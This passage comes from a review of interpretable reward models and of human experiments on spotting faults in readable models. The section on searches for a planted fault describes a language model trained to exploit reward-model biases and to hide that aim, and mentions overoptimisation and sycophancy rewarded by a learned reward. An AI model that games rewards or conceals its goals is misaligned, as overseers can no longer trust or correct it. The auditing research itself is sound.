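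But the tree can't reveal a fault in the ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit included a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on the same version of the Skywork data, probably the network Li adapted. If its bias toward vague answers carries over into the helpfulness rating, the tree's first test, on helpfulness, will still look sensible. Vagueness isn't one of the five qualities, so no rule could test for it. Unlike the copies of networks discussed earlier, Li's tree replaces only the network's final step and doesn't imitate the rest.

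A tree that compares pairs also isn't quite a reward. Near its root, Li's 27-billion-parameter version tests for helpfulness differences of about 0.03. Suppose a simplified tree picks the more helpful answer if the difference exceeds 0.03, and otherwise picks the more correct one:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.04 | 1 |
| B | 3.02 | 2 |
| C | 3.00 | 3 |

The tree then picks B over A, C over B and A over C. Giving each answer a single score cannot produce this cycle, so a developer would need another rule to turn the comparisons into rewards, which could introduce its own faults. Li reports the tree's accuracy on comparisons but does not report training a chatbot on it.

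### Reading a model's internal features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into the middle of a Llama 3 model and discarded the layers above it. The reward is then a weighted sum:

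reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Here zᵢ measures how strongly feature i responds to the answer, and wᵢ is a weight learned from preferences. The 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. GPT-4o labels each feature based on texts that activate it. A reader can look up which features raised a score, and a developer can change a feature's weight without affecting the scores of answers in which it is inactive. Zhang and colleagues report that the model also performed better than conventional reward models.

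The main weakness is that a feature's label may not show what its weight rewards. For example, feature 58353 has a small positive weight (0.0008), and its label refers to calculations and programming. Two of its three example texts are the ends of solved maths problems, with the final answer in a box. The weight might reward careful calculation or any answer that ends with a box.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward reasoning by a Llama model. A small set of features appeared to separate good reasoning from bad, but they had largely picked up whether a solution was complete. 99% of the good examples contained a boxed answer, against 69% of the bad ones. Length, the presence of a box and a properly closed reasoning section were enough to separate the groups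 fairly well (AUROC 0.70). The study examined a model that writes solutions, not a reward model, but the labels in a reward model need the same check.

*SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained reward model and keeps only the features rated most relevant to safety. Like Zhang and colleagues' approach, it shows what activates a feature but not how the layers below compute it. Similarly, each probe in *Features as Rewards* has a clear purpose, such as judging retractions, but its calculation remains hidden.

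*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, September 2025) aims to explain more of that calculation. Liu suggests that reward models contain circuits, or groups of units that work together, that specialise in rare situations. These circuits are trained on few examples, so their scores could be unreliable and easy to exploit. Liu would look for units that respond more to rare inputs than to common ones, alter their activity to confirm that they affect the score, and then add training examples for the weakest circuits. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its definitions also conflict, because one passage treats consistent responses to similar inputs as a sign of weakness, while the formula for vulnerability treats them as a sign of strength.

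### Rubrics and written reasons

Gaebler and colleagues compute the reward from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its chatbot Claude into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model grades an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the grades. To set the initial weights, they had the same model rank candidate answers using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights to its rankings.

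With Gemma 3 12B as the judge, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Anyone reading the weights could see that the reward would encourage the model to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers replaced the positive weight with a penalty and trained models on the edited reward. They then asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user had praised it and once after the user had criticised it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings, including for kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

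This is a good example of a reader finding a fault in a learned reward and correcting it before it could affect training. The fault was easy to find because the criterion had a name, everyone agreed on the right sign, and earlier studies had reported the same bias. A criterion with the right sign but too large a weight would be harder to notice.

Leaving something out of a rubric can also help keep a bias out of the reward. Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to the preference labels for a job-recommendation task. Ordinary neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the chatbots trained on them, while rubric rewards changed little. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender benefits, so the weights had no direct way to favour stereotypes. Reward trees are similarly limited to their list of measurements, but for them this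 is usually a drawback.

The grader remains opaque and can mistakenly give a flattering answer a low sycophancy grade, in which case a large penalty on sycophancy favours that answer. Gaebler and colleagues think such errors explain part of the gap that remained. Graders can also be too weak for the task. In an early version of their project, Prasad and colleagues used a language model's written grades as the reward, and the trained model made more false claims than before.

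Rubrics may also encourage long answers, because most criteria are met by including something. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer.

A language model can also explain its verdict in words, but the explanation may not match what caused the verdict. *RewardExplainer* (2026) presents a method for testing written explanations of a reward model's choices. If an explanation attributes a high score to polished language, for example, the method edits that feature of the answers and keeps the explanation only if the scores change as predicted. The method produced six suspected faults from 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, including rewards for redundant detail, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Unlike an audit, it doesn't require a person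 to list possible biases in advance, although the language model that writes the explanations still has to generate them.

### What happens under stronger optimisation

Gaebler and colleagues picked the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set and trained models to imitate them. They leave open whether the rubric would still work under reinforcement learning, where the model keeps searching for new answers that score higher. With ordinary reward models, this search often raises true quality at first and then lowers it.

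Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human raters, and they trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in true quality followed

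gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. Choosing the best of 64 answers gives a d of about 1.8, which is still before the peak, and reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

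Later work has looked at which faults the optimisation exploits. Fein and colleagues tested their length correction by choosing the best of 64 answers, which is much weaker optimisation than a full training run. Among answers to the same open-ended question, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a similar test on school mathematics, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

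*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another. If longer answers no longer get higher rewards, training may instead favour flattery or a confident tone, the two features the paper identifies as most likely to be linked to length. Some corrections also remove useful information. In one study the paper reviews, two ways of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

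## Studies of whether people can find faults in a model they can read

The researchers who found the faults in the RoboCar and Beam Rider trees had built those trees and knew the correct rewards. Experiments with outside readers give some idea of how well people find faults without that knowledge. But few of these experiments concern rewards, and most measure whether people can follow a model rather than whether they can tell when it is wrong.

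### How well people understand a reward

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) compared many ways of explaining an agent's reward. Some explanations gave the reward directly, while others used abstractions, which group related features under a broader heading. The more features the reward had, the less well people understood it and the more mental effort they reported. Direct information worked at every level of complexity, but people had a higher workload when given all or nearly all of the reward. Abstractions were the next best for understanding and were associated with a lower workload in the most complex settings.

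*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) divides understanding a reward into two parts. Feature alignment is agreement between a person and an agent about what the reward depends on and how much each feature counts. Policy alignment is agreement about how to behave under that reward. In the shooting game, for example, a reader who knows every value in the reward but doesn't realise the agent will hide has feature alignment without policy alignment.

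In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) automatically generated abstractions by grouping situations with similar rewards. They measured an explanation's complexity by how much information it keeps about the features, and its distortion by the error in predicting the reward from it. They tested people on two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. More complex explanations took more mental effort, and people understood the features less well when distortion was higher. Distortion was also related to how well people understood the policy, but only in the grid task.

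A fault that affects few situations adds little to the average error, so an explanation with low distortion can leave it out, as can a simplified copy of a network.

### Choosing the better of two rewards

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to judge rewards, which is closer to inspection. The rewards were for a 4-by-4 grid world in which an agent tries to spend as little time hungry as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty.

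Participants learned the rules, played the game and watched clips of 12 episodes ranked from best to worst. They then saw pairs of reward functions, each a simple linear formula, and chose which one better matched the ranking. The researchers counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward performed better than agents trained on the other. In two of the three conditions, participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the ranking.

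| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formulas only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Formulas and agreement score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Formulas, score and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

With only the formulas, 55% of participants scored no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". However, participants' ability to read the formulas varied a great deal, and three made no mistakes with the formulas alone.

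The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares two rankings of the same behaviours. If there are no ties, the formula is

score = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ total pairs

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car, although most people would prefer the parked car. The four behaviours (the safe trip, the risky driver, the parked car and the crash) make six pairs. The reward ranks five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

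The experiment probably overstates how much this score would help in practice. The researchers produced the ranking from the same performance measure they used to mark the choices, whereas a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes. Calculating the score requires only the return of each episode, so a developer can do it as easily for a neural network as for a tree.

### Watching a robot and correcting its reward

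*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports another experiment on rewards, in which 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The robot's earlier training had taught it too little about one of four aims, such as keeping away from a laptop. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: after a request with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its current reward, and after a message naming the aim the robot was unsure about.

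The message slightly improved the learned reward, by 0.021 on a normalised scale, when combined with a learning rule that gave the named aim more weight. The reward got slightly worse after a request with no guidance (by 0.018) and after participants watched the robot (by 0.016). Participants knew all four aims, but seeing the robot's behaviour didn't help them give better corrections. The message always named the right aim, so the experiment shows the value of knowing the fault but not whether people can find it.

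### Seeing a model's workings and correcting its mistakes

The largest experiments used models that predict apartment prices, not rewards. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online to estimate prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants could see the weights and others saw only the predictions, which were the same for both groups.

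People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the model badly overpriced. Both versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so they priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The table shows whether people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't.

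| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Corrected less with visible weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The often-repeated finding that transparency makes people worse at catching large mistakes therefore depends on the set-up. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the weights overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the odd number of bathrooms. This would also explain why the eight-feature model with visible weights gave the worst results in the first two experiments, even on typical apartments. In those experiments, people had also just guessed the model's prediction, and a good guess may have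 drawn their own estimate towards a price that was too high.

These participants were using a model rather than inspecting it for faults. The researchers had designed the unusual apartments by reading the weights and noticing that bathrooms counted for too much. They say this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. The weights therefore helped people looking for a weakness, though they seem to have distracted people trying to price an apartment. As in the tree studies, however, the people who found the weakness had built the model.

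### Longer rules and different readers

Experiments on rule-based models suggest that models become harder to read as they grow. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Almost any added complexity slowed people down, but extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated variables did.

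In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates made predictions with five kinds of rule-based model. They took less than half as long with the most concise kind as with either of the two slowest. They were least accurate with an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does, and the paper suggests that the ordering made it harder to understand. Decision trees may be hard to understand for a similar reason, because the meaning of a rule deep in a tree depends on the tests above it.

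Several experiments concern agents' policies. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, people made decisions with the help of a decision tree, a rule list or a neural network. They worked faster with the tree or the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable. But using a model to make decisions is a different task from testing it for faults.

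In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people with little computer science experience predicted an agent's behaviour better from text than from a tree, by about one extra correct answer. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well 124 people understood a neural-network agent in a strategy game. Saliency maps combined with bars showing the types of reward the agent expected improved understanding significantly compared with no explanation, but neither did so alone.

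Good performance in such studies may be weak evidence that people can find faults in a model. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) told participants to answer from the model's structure alone and to ignore any spurious correlations in it. Someone inspecting a reward model has to look for such correlations by comparing each rule with what they know about the task.

### Searches for a planted fault

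In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a language model with a hidden fault, along with a sample of its training data. Another team had trained the model to exploit what it had learned about the biases of reward models, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams discovered the aim, which shows that people can find a planted fault in a large network even though they can't read it as they would a decision tree. The exercise didn't include a readable model for comparison, and it couldn't measure false alarms because all four teams examined a faulty model.

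Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public version of the auditing game's model for testing other auditing methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) applies an automated method to the same auditing problem. The fault is in the language model, which had learned 52 false claims about reward models, including that they prefer recipes with chocolate even when it is completely inappropriate. The method picks out words associated with the model's fine-tuning, and its list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the claims.

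*How to train your model organism* (2026) uses an AI system to audit models with planted demographic biases in a clinical setting. The auditor starts with ten observations: three that show the bias, two with the demographic detail changed and five ordinary ones. It then investigates within a fixed budget, describes any bias it finds and gives a verdict of biased, clean or inconclusive. Another language model compares the description with the planted bias. The procedure could also be used to count false alarms if the test included enough models without a planted bias.

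*RewardExplainer* searches real reward models for faults that nobody planted. Retraining three reward models to counter the suspected faults improved their results on two tests of bias, which suggests that at least some of those faults were real. But without a list of the true faults, nobody can tell how many the method missed.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would ask people to find the same planted faults in trees and in networks. Researchers could build reward trees, plant a fault in half of them, and train a neural network to copy each tree. They would have to check that each network matches its tree in ordinary and invented situations, especially those where the fault appears. Training a network to copy a tree is probably easier than training a small tree to copy a network, which Kalra and Brown proposed, but it limits the test to rewards that a tree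 can express. A second set of trees and networks, trained separately on the same unbalanced recordings, would show whether the results extend to faults that arise naturally.

The faults should differ in how they might come to light:

- a rule that looks wrong, such as a reward for facing away from the goal
- a large reward in a remote corner that agents rarely visit
- a missing measurement, such as the speed of a landing craft
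- a reward for every step that makes hiding more profitable than playing

The readers should know the task but not the faults, and they should have no part in building the models. The researchers would randomly assign each reader to trees or networks and give both groups the same amount of time, including training. Both groups would have a program that scores any situation or recorded episode. Tree readers would also have the diagram and the comparisons behind each leaf, while network readers would have saliency and occlusion maps. Before opening a model, every reader would write down what the reward should depend on, because in the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting it if they had made their own estimates first.

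For each model, readers would answer "sound", "faulty" or "unsure", describe any fault and predict how an agent would behave. Graders who don't know which kind of model a reader saw would compare the description with the planted fault, so that a lucky guess of "faulty" wouldn't count as finding it. The researchers could pay for correct answers, as in *STL* (2023), where people checking specifications for robot plans earned $0.67 for each correct answer. They would also train agents on every reward to find out which faults matter and whether the predictions were right.

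Counting false alarms could reverse the result. Suppose tree readers find the fault in 8 of 10 faulty models but also flag 5 of 10 sound ones, while network readers find the fault in 6 and flag 1 sound model. Tree readers find more faults, but if only 10 of every 100 models are faulty in practice, they would raise 53 alarms, 8 of them real, while network readers would raise 15, 6 of them real.

The experiment would need more people than the reward studies, which had 11 and 12 participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 80% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, each group would have to make about 80 judgements of faulty models. If every reader judged four faulty models and four sound ones, each group would need 20 readers, and somewhat more because one person's answers aren't independent. At half an hour per model, 40 readers would spend a total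 of 160 hours.

The researchers would also have to vary the size of the trees. An advantage for a tree with three nodes might disappear with 15 nodes. Kalra and Brown already had trouble explaining how their own tree of that size sorted digits.
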